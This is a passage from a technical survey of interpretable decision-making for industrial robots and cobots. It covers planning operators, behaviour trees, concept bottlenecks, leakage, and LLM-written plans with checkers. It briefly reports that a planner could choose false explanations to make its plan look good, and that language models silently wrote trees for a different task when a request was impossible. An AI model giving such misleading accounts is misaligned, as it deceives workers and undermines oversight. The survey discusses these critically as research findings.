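  :precondition (and (holding torque-driver)
                     (at-station ?w)
                     (hand-free ?w))
  :effect (and (has ?w torque-driver)
               (gripper-empty)
               (not (holding torque-driver))
               (not (hand-free ?w))))
```

The variable ?w stands for any worker. The cobot must be holding the driver, and the worker must be at the station with a free hand. After the handover, the worker has the driver and the gripper is empty. The two effects with "not" remove facts that no longer hold. In classical planning, a state is the set of all facts that are true, and an action changes it as follows:

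new state = (old state − facts the action removes) ∪ facts the action adds

A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. If the driver is still on its rack, the plan might be to pick it up, move to the station and hand it over. Each action has a cost, and a plan is *optimal* if no other plan reaches the goal at a lower total cost.

Suppose a fitter is holding a panel with both hands and asks the cobot, "Why did you not hand it over?" The software compares the preconditions of the handover action with the current state. It finds that the cobot is holding the driver and the fitter is at the station, but the fact (hand-free fitter) is missing, so it can answer, "Because you don't have a free hand." The answer is faithful because the missing fact prevented the planner from using the action.

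The cobot's answer may still be false. Classical planning makes the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the state as false. The fact could be missing because the camera has seen the panel or because it has lost sight of the fitter's hands, and the cobot would give the same answer either way. An engineer could fix this by adding a precondition that the cobot can see the fitter's hands. A reader of the operator could also notice that it doesn't require the driver to be switched off.

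Sometimes every precondition holds and the planner has found a faster plan, such as bringing the screws first. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the worker's question as a new constraint on the problem. The planner looks for a plan that satisfies the constraint, here one that starts with the handover. The worker can then compare the two plans and see, for example, that the new one takes 20 seconds longer.

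The same notation can describe what people do. *A generic ontology and recovery protocols for Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) systems* (Skarzynski, Stepniak and colleagues, 2020) gives the tasks of both people and robots preconditions and effects. It also defines *safeguards*, which pair a dangerous situation with one or more safe situations that the system must be able to reach from it. The simulated experiments were still in progress at publication.

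### How a behaviour tree runs

A plan lists what to do but not how to react if something changes halfway through. Behaviour trees, which emerged in the video game industry, handle such changes. At regular intervals the software sends a signal called a *tick* from the root of the tree to its branches, usually from left to right. Each node that receives the tick returns "success", "failure" or "running". Four types of node are enough for a simple tree:

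- A *condition* checks a fact and immediately returns success or failure.
- An *action* makes the robot do something and returns "running" until it has finished or failed.
- A *sequence* ticks its children in order and moves on only when a child succeeds. It succeeds if they all do.
- A *fallback* also ticks its children in order, but moves on only when a child fails. It succeeds as soon as one of them does.

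A small tree for the handover might be:

- Sequence: hand over the torque driver
  - Condition: the gripper is holding the driver
  - Fallback: keep the path clear
    - Condition: no hand is between the arm and the handover point
    - Action: stop and wait
  - Action: extend the arm to the handover point
  - Action: release the driver when the fitter pulls

The following table traces the tree when the fitter reaches for a screw and puts his hand in the arm's way. A dash means the tick did not reach the node.

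| Moment | Holding driver? | Path clear? | Stop and wait | Extend arm | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm sets off | success | success | – | running | – |
| Hand is in the way | success | failure | running | – | – |
| Hand is gone | success | success | – | running | – |
| Arm arrives | success | success | – | success | running |
| Fitter pulls the driver | success | success | – | success | success |

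When the hand is in the way, the fallback tries its second child and the arm waits. The tick no longer reaches "extend arm", so the software interrupts that action. If the fitter asks why the arm has stopped, the program can read from the state of the nodes that the arm is waiting because a hand is between it and the handover point. The tree on the screen is also the program that runs the robot, so at this level the explanation can't differ from the decision.

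The reader still has to know how the nodes work. Some sequences have *memory*, which means they skip children that have already succeeded. With memory, the sequence above would check the path only once, before the arm set off, so the arm would keep moving towards the hand. The two trees would have the same nodes and labels and might differ on screen only by an asterisk, so a fitter could easily mistake the dangerous tree for the safe one.

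The tick rate matters too. At ten ticks per second, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 2.5 cm between checks, and a tree cannot replace the robot's protective stop. Size also limits readability. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, generated 5,204 trees from those in open-source robotics projects. The generated trees average about 11 nodes, which a person can follow, but the largest has 157.

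### SkiROS2: from stored facts to a running tree

Mayr, Rovida and Krueger (2023) describe SkiROS2, a platform for industrial robots that combines a knowledge graph, a planner and behaviour trees. They object that many robot programs hide knowledge in if-else statements that only the programmer knows about. SkiROS2 instead keeps this knowledge in a *world model*, a graph of triples in the standard Resource Description Framework (RDF) format. The world model describes the robot's parts, the objects and locations around it, and its skills.

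A *skill* is a procedure that changes the world, such as picking up an object. Its description can include preconditions, *hold-conditions* that the software checks at every tick, and *postconditions* that it checks at the end. The skill fails if a hold-condition stops being true. Before the "pick" skill starts, the gripper must be empty and the object must be in a known container. The robot must stay at that container while it works, and afterwards the gripper must be holding the object.

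To give the robot a task, a user specifies a goal, for example that location B should contain object A. SkiROS2 then works in four steps:

1. It generates the PDDL operators from the skill descriptions and the initial state from the world model, so nobody has to maintain a separate planning file.
2. A planner finds a series of skills, such as drive to workstation A, pick up the object, drive to workstation B and put it down.
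3. The software converts the plan into a behaviour tree and fills in missing details from the world model. If the plan specifies which arm to use, for example, it can look up which gripper is attached.
4. The robot runs the tree.

People can therefore read the same descriptions that the planner uses. However, the conditions refer to the world model, not directly to the world. Mayr and colleagues include a mock-up of the "pick" skill that waits for one second and then changes the world model to show the object in the gripper. The postcondition that the gripper contains the object is then true in the world model, although the arm has not moved. The mock-up is useful for testing software, but it shows that a postcondition is only as reliable as the sensor or program that updates the world model.

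The 2023 paper describes three uses. In the first, a mobile robot moves objects between workstations, with full support for planning. In the second, two arms insert a piston into a real engine block and abort the attempt if the force exceeds a limit. The piston skills lack the preconditions and postconditions needed for automatic planning, so engineers must specify the order of the steps. In the third, robots learn tasks such as pushing an object. The paper reports no success rates for these uses and no test of whether operators understand the system. It claims that the graphical interface makes the system easier for non-experts to use, but gives no data to support this.

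### Learning only the numbers

An earlier study, *Skill-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Industrial Robot Tasks* (Mayr, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), does report success rates. It used the predecessor of SkiROS2 to have a robot arm push an unevenly weighted object into position and insert a peg into a hole with a radius 1.5 mm larger than the peg's. Readable knowledge alone was not enough for these tasks, and plans without learned settings performed poorly on both.

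The planner still chose the skills and their order, and the learning algorithm could change only certain numbers, which for the peg were the downward force, the radius of the circular search for the hole, and the speed of that search. In each learning run, the algorithm tried 400 combinations in simulation, each under seven slightly different conditions. It rewarded successful insertion and low force as separate objectives. The operator then received about six options on average, of which the more successful used more force, and chose one for the real robot.

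With the best learned settings, the robot inserted the peg in 96% of attempts on average. Six robot operators who chose the settings by hand achieved 52.2%, after about 32 minutes and 39 trials each, and random settings achieved 41%. In the pushing task, four of the six operators found settings that worked from every starting position, while the other two operators' settings worked in 50% and 17% of attempts.

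The comparison somewhat favours the learned settings, because it uses the best of them but averages all six operators. The algorithm also had about 2,800 simulated attempts per run. Still, the gap for the peg is large, and the result shows that a robot can learn a delicate task while keeping its readable plan. The study did not include a neural network controller, so it doesn't measure whether the readable structure reduced performance.

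The goal, the order of the skills, their conditions and the current value of each parameter stay readable. A technician can see how hard the robot presses and can reduce the force. The technician can't read why the force has that value, because the value comes from thousands of simulated attempts and not from a rule. Some skills may also contain components that nobody can read, such as a neural network that locates objects.

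Adding more learning to a system can reduce how much of it people can read. *Flexible and Adaptive Manufacturing* (Mayr, Ahmad and Krueger, 2023) describes an extension in which a statistical model predicts the parameters for new variations of a task. A technician can still read a parameter such as the force, but would have to understand the model to find out why the value differs from yesterday's.

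### When a correct plan puzzles the worker

Suppose a fitter asks for the torque driver and the cobot takes it to a test bench first. The plan is correct, because drivers on this line need a check after every 5,000 screws, but the fitter doesn't know this. Showing him the whole plan would only confirm that the cobot is making a detour, so the explanation needs to tell him about the required check.

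Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, develop this idea with Subbarao Kambhampati, who later proposed symbols as a common language. They distinguish the robot's model of the task from the person's and define an explanation as a change to the person's model. The best explanation is the smallest set of corrections after which

cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest possible plan

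with both costs calculated in the person's corrected model. Once this equation holds, the person has no reason to expect a different plan.

Their example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger would expect a three-step plan without the tucking, so tucking looks like a waste of time. The software searches for corrections to the person's understanding of the robot and finds that one is enough: driving requires a tucked arm. With this precondition, the three-step plan is impossible and the robot's plan is the shortest.

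The explanation leaves out that driving also requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. This keeps it short, but if the person later learns that the torso must be low, they will expect a separate crouching action and the plan will seem wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also compute explanations that remain valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For the Fetch, such an explanation consists of the two omitted facts.

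They tested the method on standard planning problems, creating the "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. In planetary rover problems, the two models differed in ten ways, but one or two corrections were enough. In logistics problems with five differences, the explanation needed four or all five corrections, so the method saved little. Finding the smallest explanation can also be slow. For one problem with toy blocks, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

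This evaluation involved no human participants and assumed that the robot already had an exact PDDL model of the person's beliefs and that the person could plan as well as the software. A cobot would have to infer what the fitter believes, and if it made a mistake, it could explain something he already knows. The smallest explanation also may not be the best. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that several explanations can be equally small and that users value them differently.

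The method assumes that the robot's model is correct, but in a plant the worker may be right instead. For example, the fitter might know that a colleague checked the driver an hour ago. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a dialogue in which the person corrects the robot. They also point out that if explanations did not have to agree with the robot's model, a planner could choose false ones that make its plan look good. A false explanation could satisfy the fitter as well as a true one, so a manufacturer that wants calibrated trust would have to ensure that explanations agree with the robot's model.

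### Plans and trees written by language models

Few fitters can write PDDL or build a behaviour tree, so several research groups have a language model write the plan or tree from an instruction in everyday language. A conventional program then checks it before the robot acts. The robot executes this readable text, whereas in the Barcelona experiments the language model only rewrote a report. The text is therefore a faithful account of what the robot is trying to do, but not of why the language model chose that plan or tree.

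The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) steps through a PDDL plan, comparing each action's preconditions with the current state, and then checks that the goal holds at the end. If a plan puts the handover of the torque driver before its pickup, a program like this can report that (holding torque-driver) is missing. For robotic assembly, *Bridging Semantics and Physical Execution* (2026) returns the failed plan, the reasons for the failure and some guidance to the language model, which then tries again.

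Checkers can also enforce safety rules. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) translates rules from plain language into temporal logic, which can express that one step must come before another or that two things must never happen together. In the smallest scenario, two robots carried three parts to a shared assembly station under two such rules. Izzo and colleagues use one program to reject behaviour trees with invalid syntax or unknown actions, and another to have the language model rewrite part of a tree that fails while running. They tested their own small model and several general ones on 52 simulated tasks. The table shows how often the systems failed when the language model received no worked example.

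| System | What counts as failure | Without checks | With checks and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, smallest scenario | A safety rule not satisfied | 50% | 7.5% |
| Izzo and colleagues, BTGenBot-2 | Task not completed | 15% | 10% |
| Izzo and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 | Task not completed | 35% | 23% |

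Checking helped in every case, but failures remained. BTGenBot-2 failed four times on the 16 hardest tasks, with or without checks. These tasks were designed to differ from the trees in its training data. Claude Opus 4.1, a general model from 2025, failed 12 times on the same tasks without checks and nine times with them. Giving BTGenBot-2 one worked example reduced its overall failure rate with checks to 2%. The tests on real robots covered only the 18 easy tasks. The robots completed 17 of them when the model had three attempts, and all 18 with error recovery.

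A newer general model did better in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026). The robot provides a "contract" that lists its skills, the permitted types of node and templates for common tasks. A language model uses the contract to write a tree, and a program on the robot rejects the tree if it doesn't conform. With templates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 4 of 110 simulated tasks. The much smaller Gemma4:31b failed on 19 with templates and 55 without them.

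In 50 of those 55 failures, the tree passed the check. Most caused an error while running, for example because the robot tried to grasp something with its gripper already full. Thirteen ran to the end without achieving the goal. The program checked that each skill existed and had valid settings, but not that the skills made sense in that order. A checker that tracks preconditions could catch some of these errors, if somebody has written the preconditions correctly.

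No such check can show that the plan is what the person meant. Salfity and colleagues also gave the models ten requests that the robot could not carry out. In simulation, Sonnet refused seven and Gemma refused five. With the physical robot's list of skills, both refused seven. In most of the remaining cases, the model wrote a valid tree for a different task that the robot could do. If asked to call the lift, for example, it might have the robot drive to the lift and wait. Every node in such a tree is readable and accurate, but only someone who compared the tree with the original request would notice the substitution.

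Names can also affect what a language model plans, although they make no difference to a classical planner. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) replaced all names in a set of planning problems with random strings. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original problems but none of the renamed ones. With ordinary names, stronger models matched or outperformed classical planners on some types of problem. An engineer who changes a label to make it clearer to workers could also change the plan, so they would need to test the system again.

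Other failures do not show in the written plan. *Lang2Manip* (2025) reports that a robot arm completed 85% of 20 trials. The language model made errors in the written plan in 10% of them, but most failures arose because the arm could not reach the object or the model had chosen a wrong position. A worker reading "pick up the driver" would have no warning of either problem. Some published success rates are also hard to interpret. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) gives an overall success rate of 96% over 20 scenarios but only 92% to 95% for the individual stages. If every run had to pass all the stages, the overall rate could not be higher than the lowest stage rate.

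These experiments show that engineers can build robots that turn ordinary instructions into readable plans and act on them. They do not show that the plans help workers, because success meant that the robot completed the task, whether or not anybody read the plan. Salfity and colleagues mention that an operator could inspect the tree or read a summary of it before the robot moves, but they did not test either. In one of their trials, the instruction was to pan back and forth, but the tree made the robot spin continuously. Only a user study could show whether an operator would have noticed the mismatch in time.

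Workers may need to read the plan most when something goes wrong. According to *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), most earlier systems of this kind rely on a person to intervene after a failure. The fitter then has to find the faulty step while the line is stopped, and a behaviour tree that shows which node failed could save time. But the tree could send him to the wrong step if the fault was an earlier camera error that it recorded as a success.

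## Tests of learned models that decide through named concepts

Planning languages and behaviour trees suit robots whose skills and conditions engineers can list in advance. Many researchers now train neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in everyday language directly into arm movements. Such a network contains no plan or stored fact that a fitter could read. Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) observed in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* that most real-world robots were still interpretable by construction, and that the few neural networks running on them mostly detected objects. If the newer networks also take over the decisions, robots will stop being interpretable unless engineers find another way to make them so.

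In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed how ready the newer models are for factories. A *robotic foundation model* learns from large and varied data, so engineers can adapt it to new tasks or robots with little extra work. The researchers rated 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria. They used a language model to help make the 48,276 decisions and compared its results with expert judgements. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and tended to do well in a few narrow areas.

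The criteria also cover safety, speed and the cost of integration, among other things, so the overall result doesn't measure how opaque the models are. Some foundation models can produce an explanation when they fail, but the same network generates that explanation, and it may not be faithful.

### How a concept bottleneck works

A *concept bottleneck* keeps the neural network but makes its decision depend on named properties. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It has two stages:

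image → concept scores → decision

The first stage is a neural network that scores the image on each concept in a fixed list, usually from 0 to 1. The second stage receives only these scores and is often a weighted sum, which people can read. The scores provide a checkpoint like the one in the Airbus system, but here a training algorithm learns both stages from examples.

Suppose an inspection assistant checks photographs of turbine blades for marks. It rejects a blade if

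0.6 × crack + 0.2 × dent + 0.3 × near the edge ≥ 0.5

(The numbers in this example are invented.) For one photograph the scores are 0.8 for "crack", 0.1 for "dent" and 0.9 for "near the edge". The total is 0.48 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.77, so the assistant rejects the blade. The inspector looks through a magnifier, finds that the supposed crack is a line of polishing paste, and changes the crack score to 0. The total falls to 0.29 and the assistant accepts the blade. Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*. A saliency map might have highlighted the same line, but the inspector could not have used it to correct the mistake.

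The inspector can also object to the rule itself. If a mark in the middle of a blade scores 0.8 for crack and 0 for the other two concepts, its total is 0.48 and the blade passes. An experienced inspector would probably ask why a likely crack is acceptable there.

### How a score can carry more than its name

The second stage uses only the concept scores, but the scores may contain information that the concept names don't describe. This is called *leakage*, and it means that the concepts people read no longer reliably show what produced the decision.

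Suppose blades from one supplier often have hidden pores and a slightly duller surface, and no concept on the list covers either property. If training rewards correct verdicts as well as correct concepts, the first stage may learn to give uncracked dull blades a crack score of 0.4 and uncracked shiny blades 0.05. An engineer who reads anything below 0.5 as "no crack" would find both scores correct.

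Suppose a dull blade and a shiny blade each have a harmless mark near the edge and the same other scores as before. The assistant rejects the dull blade because its total is 0.24 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.53, and accepts the shiny one because its total is 0.32. The dull surface changes the decision, although the screen lists only cracks, dents and edges.

Leakage also affects corrections. If the inspector sees that the dull blade has no crack and changes its crack score from 0.4 to 0, the total falls to 0.29 and the assistant accepts a blade that may well have pores. The correction was accurate, but it removed information the verdict depended on.

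An engineer could check for the problem by comparing blades that have the same correct labels to see whether their scores still distinguish the suppliers. Measuring how often the concepts are right would not reveal it. Another test is to round every score to 0 or 1 and see how much the verdicts get worse. If they get much worse, that suggests the problem but doesn't prove it, because rounding also discards legitimate doubt about whether a mark is a crack.

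Permanent rounding is one remedy. Engineers can also train the two stages separately, the first to predict the concept labels and the second to decide from the correct labels. Neither stage then benefits from hidden information, but the assistant may miss the porous blades. A third option is to add "pores" or "dull surface" to the list, which lets the assistant use the information openly if somebody knows it matters and can label it. A fourth is to allow an unnamed extra input and display how much it contributed, so the inspector can at least see how much of the verdict the concepts leave unexplained.

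### ConceptTree: choosing a robot's next skill

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested named concepts on a real robot arm with four household tasks: storing fruit and snacks, heating bread, preparing iced cola and brewing coffee. Each task takes 7 to 11 steps. At each step, the system chooses a skill, such as opening the microwave, and a separate neural controller moves the arm.

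The researchers built the system in four stages:

1. A language model proposed yes-or-no concepts for each task, such as "bread inside microwave". People removed those that were ambiguous, redundant or irrelevant, which left 11 to 21 per task.
2. GPT-5.1, a model that can interpret images, labelled each concept as true or false in photographs from five demonstrations of the task.
3. A small trainable layer on top of an existing image network learned to predict these labels as scores between 0 and 1.
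4. A decision tree learned to choose the skill. Each branching point compares one score with a threshold.

The robot runs without GPT-5.1. The tree makes three to six comparisons per decision on average, so an operator could follow a decision from start to finish. A weighted sum of the same concepts used 16 to 19 weights for each skill.

The main measure was the *completion rate*, the share of a task's steps completed before the first wrong choice. If the first mistake comes at step five of nine, the rate is 4/9, or 44%. The first three systems in the table also use information from the previous step.

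| System | Fruit and snacks | Bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model choosing skills directly | 43% | 68% | 20% | 5% |
| Weighted sum of concepts | 100% | 80% | 87% | 18% |
| ConceptTree | 95% | 85% | 95% | 37% |
| ConceptTree without the previous step | 96% | 36% | 78% | 23% |

ConceptTree did much better than the opaque vision-language model, but the comparison is uneven. The vision-language model worked from a description of the task, while ConceptTree had learned from demonstrations that always followed the same order. The experiment didn't include an opaque network trained on the same demonstrations, so it can't show whether deciding through concepts lowers or raises accuracy.

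The completion rates also measure how well the system chose skills, not how often the arm finished tasks. When the system chose the wrong skill, the researchers recorded the error, ran the correct skill and continued. The controllers that moved the arm succeeded more than 90% of the time. If each skill succeeded exactly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the arm would complete nine in a row in about 39% of attempts (0.9⁹), and a person reading the tree could not foresee the failures.

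The results for bread show how a missing concept can limit a system. When the microwave door is open and the bread is inside, the robot should close the door if the bread is cold but take the bread out if it is hot. None of the 11 concepts covers whether the robot has heated the bread, so the tree cannot distinguish the two situations. Scores from the previous step can separate them, because the door was open before one and closed before the other. This probably explains much of the rise from 36% to 85%. A cook could have spotted the gap by reading the list of concepts, whereas such a gap is harder to find in an ordinary network.

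### Signs of leakage in ConceptTree

ConceptTree's training gives the concept scores a second purpose. The algorithm minimises

concept error + λ × skill error

The first term measures how far the scores are from GPT-5.1's labels. The second measures how badly a simple model predicts the correct skill from the scores. The second term doesn't measure whether the scores are right about a cup being full or a door being open. Any change in the scores that makes the skill easier to predict lowers it, and this incentive can cause leakage.

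Wen and colleagues varied λ and reported the result for the best tree depth at each setting. In the coffee task, the completion rate rose from 44% with λ = 0 to 80% with λ = 1. In the cola task, it fell from 95% with λ = 0.05 to 75% with λ = 1. They suggest that the second term helps when the stages of a task look alike, but can distort the concepts when they are already easy to tell apart.

The gain for coffee could mean that the scores carried useful information beyond their names, or that the second term helped the layer to recognise the concepts in new images. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the paper doesn't report how accurate the concept scores were at each value of λ. A manufacturer that used this method would need to measure both concept accuracy and completion, or it might choose the setting with the best performance and the least trustworthy labels.

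The thresholds also make the labels harder to interpret. In one case, the tree treated a cabinet door as open only if its score was above 0.29. A score of 0.35 would therefore count as open, but a display that rounded at 0.5 would show the door as closed. To reflect the tree's decision faithfully, the display would have to show the tree's threshold next to the score.

### Correcting a concept, and checking the labels

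In one example from the bread task, the robot should have closed the microwave but chose to open it. The bread was inside, but the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555 and the tree required more than 0.578. When the researchers changed this one score to 1, the tree chose the correct skill. They show a similar correction for each of the other tasks.

To find the faulty concept, the method compares the path the tree took with the nearest path that ends in the correct skill, so someone must already know which skill is correct. The first comparison where the two paths separate is the one to change. The correction doesn't change the network, which may misread the same scene next time. The examples show that a single correction can work, but the paper doesn't report how often one is enough, and no operator tried to make one while working with the robot.

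The labels need checking. GPT-5.1 was instructed to answer "no" whenever it was uncertain, so "no" can mean that the bread is outside the microwave or that the camera can't see it. A worker reading the concept could not tell which. Treating uncertainty as "no" resembles the closed-world assumption. GPT-5.1 also labelled only the first of every 50 images, and the other 49 received the same labels even if the scene had changed.

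Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be unreliable for subtle states and complex spatial relations, but they report no error rate. Only 180 images across the four tasks needed direct labelling, so people could have checked them all. Without that check, nobody can tell whether a low concept score comes from a poor training label or a mistake by the trained layer.

### Looking for concepts in a finished network

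Many companies will already have a network that was never designed around concepts. Sagar and colleagues developed BaTCAVe to explain such networks. It uses concept activation vectors, which the Airbus system also uses to detect textures. An engineer first uses example images to find the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept such as "dark". For each test image, the software then calculates whether a small step in that direction would make a particular action more likely. The concept's score is the share of test images for which it would.

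When examples are limited, many directions can often separate images of the concept from other images, and their scores may differ. BaTCAVe therefore samples many plausible directions and reports how much their scores vary. If the directions can't separate new images, the engineer should disregard the explanation. If they separate the images well but their scores vary widely, several explanations are possible. The engineer can still use the average score, but it may not give the best explanation. The researchers consider an explanation highly trustworthy when the directions separate the images accurately and their scores vary little.

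In one experiment, the researchers trained a small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box, using 175 images with an obstacle and 175 without. The network classified every validation image correctly. Twenty engineering students who had trained neural networks read a description of the set-up and saw the training images, and many expected the network to have learned the colour orange. BaTCAVe indicated that the network had learned to distinguish dark objects from light ones. The researchers then varied the brightness of the box and confirmed that darkness affected the decision. A robot like this might therefore fail to avoid a pale box in a workshop.

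This is stronger evidence than a plausible story, because the researchers changed the property and observed the result. But BaTCAVe can only score the concepts people supply. If nobody had thought of darkness, orange might have been the best explanation on the list. The method also doesn't change how the network decides, so an engineer who dislikes the result has to retrain the network.

A concept bottleneck bases its decision only on a list of concept scores, and BaTCAVe tests which properties influence a network's output, so the two could work together. In the blade example, an engineer could use BaTCAVe to test whether dull surfaces raise the crack score. If they do, the score's name is misleading, even if the assistant's verdicts are often right.

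### Structured knowledge around a language model

Engineers can also surround a language model with stored facts, calculations and checks. People can then inspect the parts of its output that come from this structure, but the model may write the rest freely.

Chen and Guo (2025), in *Towards Logic-Aware Manipulation*, designed a record that describes a robot's physical task in eight fields: the object, the mechanism, the preconditions, the type of contact, the movement, its timing, the tolerances and the forces. In their example, a robot takes an empty spool off a 3D printer. The record requires the printer to be idle and cool, allows a grip force of 4 to 8 newtons per finger, and limits speed near people to 250 millimetres per second. Because a model shouldn't guess a force limit from a photograph, the numbers come from machine documents, the layout of the work cell and operators' experience.

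The researchers asked GPT-4o for ten plans with the record and ten without it. All the plans also drew on a short description and three camera images.

| Measure | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Required steps included | 68% | 94% |
| Correct order | 50% | 92% |
| Safety conditions mentioned | 66% | 88% |
| Contact and tolerances specified | 35% | 89% |

The record clearly affected the plans, but it also gave GPT-4o most of the points on which the researchers then scored them, so the test partly measures how well GPT-4o copied those points. Even so, some plans left out safety conditions that were in the prompt. The scoring is also not entirely clear, because the paper defines correct order as a share of plans, and a share of ten plans can't be 92%.

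In this design, software looks up the force limit as a stored value, and GPT-4o reads that value before writing the plan as text. In the full design, the robot's controller would enforce the limits, so the arm would stay within the maximum force even if the plan omitted it. Chen and Guo did not test this on a robot, and an operator still removes the spool by hand.

### Calculated offsets and written explanations

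*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system that gives calculation a larger role. MAKA helps engineers correct errors in machining titanium rotor blades. One language-model agent interprets the engineer's question, another runs calculation programs, and a third retrieves facts from a knowledge graph. A fourth agent, the critic, is supposed to reject any number that didn't come from a program and any constraint without a supporting triple. It can ask for a revision or refer the case to a person.

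The researchers made 16 blades and measured each at 15 pairs of points. MAKA's programs divide the deviation from the intended shape at each pair into parts:

deviation of blade n = tool-path error + constant remainder + drift × (n − 1) + scatter

The tool-path error comes from a simulation of the machine, and the remainder and the drift come from fitting a straight line to the measurements. For example, if the tool-path error is 0.002 inches, the remainder 0.003 inches and the drift 0.0001 inches per blade (invented values), the expected deviation of the sixteenth blade is 0.002 + 0.003 + 15 × 0.0001 = 0.0065 inches.

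An engineer can check every term, but a term's name may not cover everything that affects its value. MAKA uses the drift as a sign of tool wear, though a machine that slowly warmed up could produce the same trend. Hoang and colleagues therefore call the drift a proxy, and they don't claim that the remainder measures only how far the blade bends.

To correct an error, MAKA converts it into two tool settings, using the tool's tilt of 25°:

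length offset = correction × cos 25°

radius offset = correction × sin 25°

For one pair of points it returned offsets of 0.002497 and 0.001164, which the structure determines. The second divided by the first is 0.466, the tangent of 25°, so a reader can confirm with a calculator that the two agree with the formula.

It seems to have less control over another published answer. A user gave MAKA a picture of simulation results and asked which cutting parameters caused the least deviation. The answer cites the picture as the source of its figures, but none of the main tools listed in the paper reads images. The language model therefore appears to have read the numbers itself, which the rule about calculation programs was meant to prevent. The answer also warns about tool wear and coolant without showing triples to support the warnings.

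In a third answer, the model uses facts retrieved from the knowledge graph to explain why the blades bend. The graph holds 2,701 triples that a language model extracted from four research papers. Three of the papers mainly concern turning, in which the workpiece rotates, but the researchers milled their blades. A triple that is true of the study it came from may therefore not explain the blade an engineer is examining. The explanation is tentative, as the observed pattern is described only as "likely" reflecting certain cutting conditions.

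The researchers tested MAKA's parts separately. Access to the graph raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 47% to 57%, although the questions came from the titanium literature the graph was built on. To test the critic, the researchers removed some of the hints about which programs to run. With the critic, MAKA found all the missing programs in 61% of the affected trials. In simulation, MAKA's corrections reduced the predicted deviation from about 0.01 to about 0.001 inches over most of the blade. The researchers did not machine new blades with these corrections or study how engineers used the advice.

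### A proposal for dividing decisions between people and AI

Scaraggi and colleagues propose a broader design, NeSy-HAIC (neurosymbolic human-AI collaboration), in which people and AI components share one store of rules, ontologies and knowledge graphs. One component decides in advance whether a person or the AI should do a task. Another checks the AI's output and calls in a person if it looks unreliable. People can edit the shared knowledge, and a third component can add to it from experience.

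The paper illustrates the design with semi-autonomous driving and computer security alerts. In the driving example, one rule gives control to the AI when the driver is too tired, and another gives control to the driver when the AI's vision fails. Anyone who reads both rules can see that they conflict when the driver is tired and the camera is faulty. A designer could add a third rule for that case before the car is on the road, for example that the car must slow down and stop. But readable rules would not help if the system misjudged how tired the driver was.

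How the AI uses a rule matters as much as whether people can read it. A *hard constraint* blocks every action that breaks the rule. A *soft constraint* only adds a penalty during training:

training loss = prediction error + λ × degree of rule violation

A network trained with such a penalty may still break the rule in a new situation. With either a penalty or a hard constraint, a cobot's screen could display "never move while a hand is in the work area", but only the hard constraint would reliably stop the arm, and only if the sensors detected the hand. Scaraggi and colleagues prefer hard constraints where obeying the rules is essential.

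One variant of the concept bottleneck can refer either a doubtful concept or the whole decision to a person. A blade-inspection assistant of this kind could ask "Is this line a crack?" and use the inspector's answer to reach a verdict. The inspector's time would then go to the part of the decision that the network found difficult, but the inspector would still need to see the rest of the blade to notice a fault the assistant hadn't asked about.

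NeSy-HAIC is still a conceptual framework, and Scaraggi and colleagues report no implementation or experiment. They compare it conceptually with two existing systems, neither of which makes full use of symbolic rules. The unsolved problems they list include symbol grounding, the effort of maintaining the knowledge, and the validation of systems that include people.

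## Controlled experiments on comprehension and reliance

Researchers usually assign participants at random to different displays, keep everything else the same, and compare what the groups do to test whether people read a plan or rule correctly and, as a result, rely on the agent more wisely. Most participants so far have been students or people recruited online, and few studies have involved factory or plant staff.

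### Reading logic, tables and rules

Some words in an ontology mean something different in logic from what they mean in everyday speech. Suppose an ontology defines a safe crate as a crate that contains only cooled parts:

SafeCrate ≡ Crate ∧ ∀contains.CooledPart

The sign ∀ means "only". An empty crate meets the definition because it contains nothing that isn't a cooled part, though many readers will picture a crate full of cooled parts. The open-world assumption may also surprise them. If the program has a record of five parts in a crate, all of them cooled, it still can't classify the crate as safe, because there could be a sixth, unrecorded part.

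Horridge, Bail and colleagues (2011), in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications*, studied how hard justifications are to understand for people who already use the Web Ontology Language (OWL). A *justification* is a minimal set of statements from which a conclusion follows, and engineers read justifications to find out why a reasoning program has reached an absurd result. In one example, five statements about films imply that there are no people. One statement counts anything as R-rated if all its violence levels are high, which is trivially true of anything without a violence level. Everything R-rated is a film, so everything without a violence level is a film. Another statement implies that everything with a violence level is also a film. Everything is therefore a film, and since no person is a film, there can be no people. Each statement looks harmless, so an engineer who checks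 them one at a time may not find the fault.

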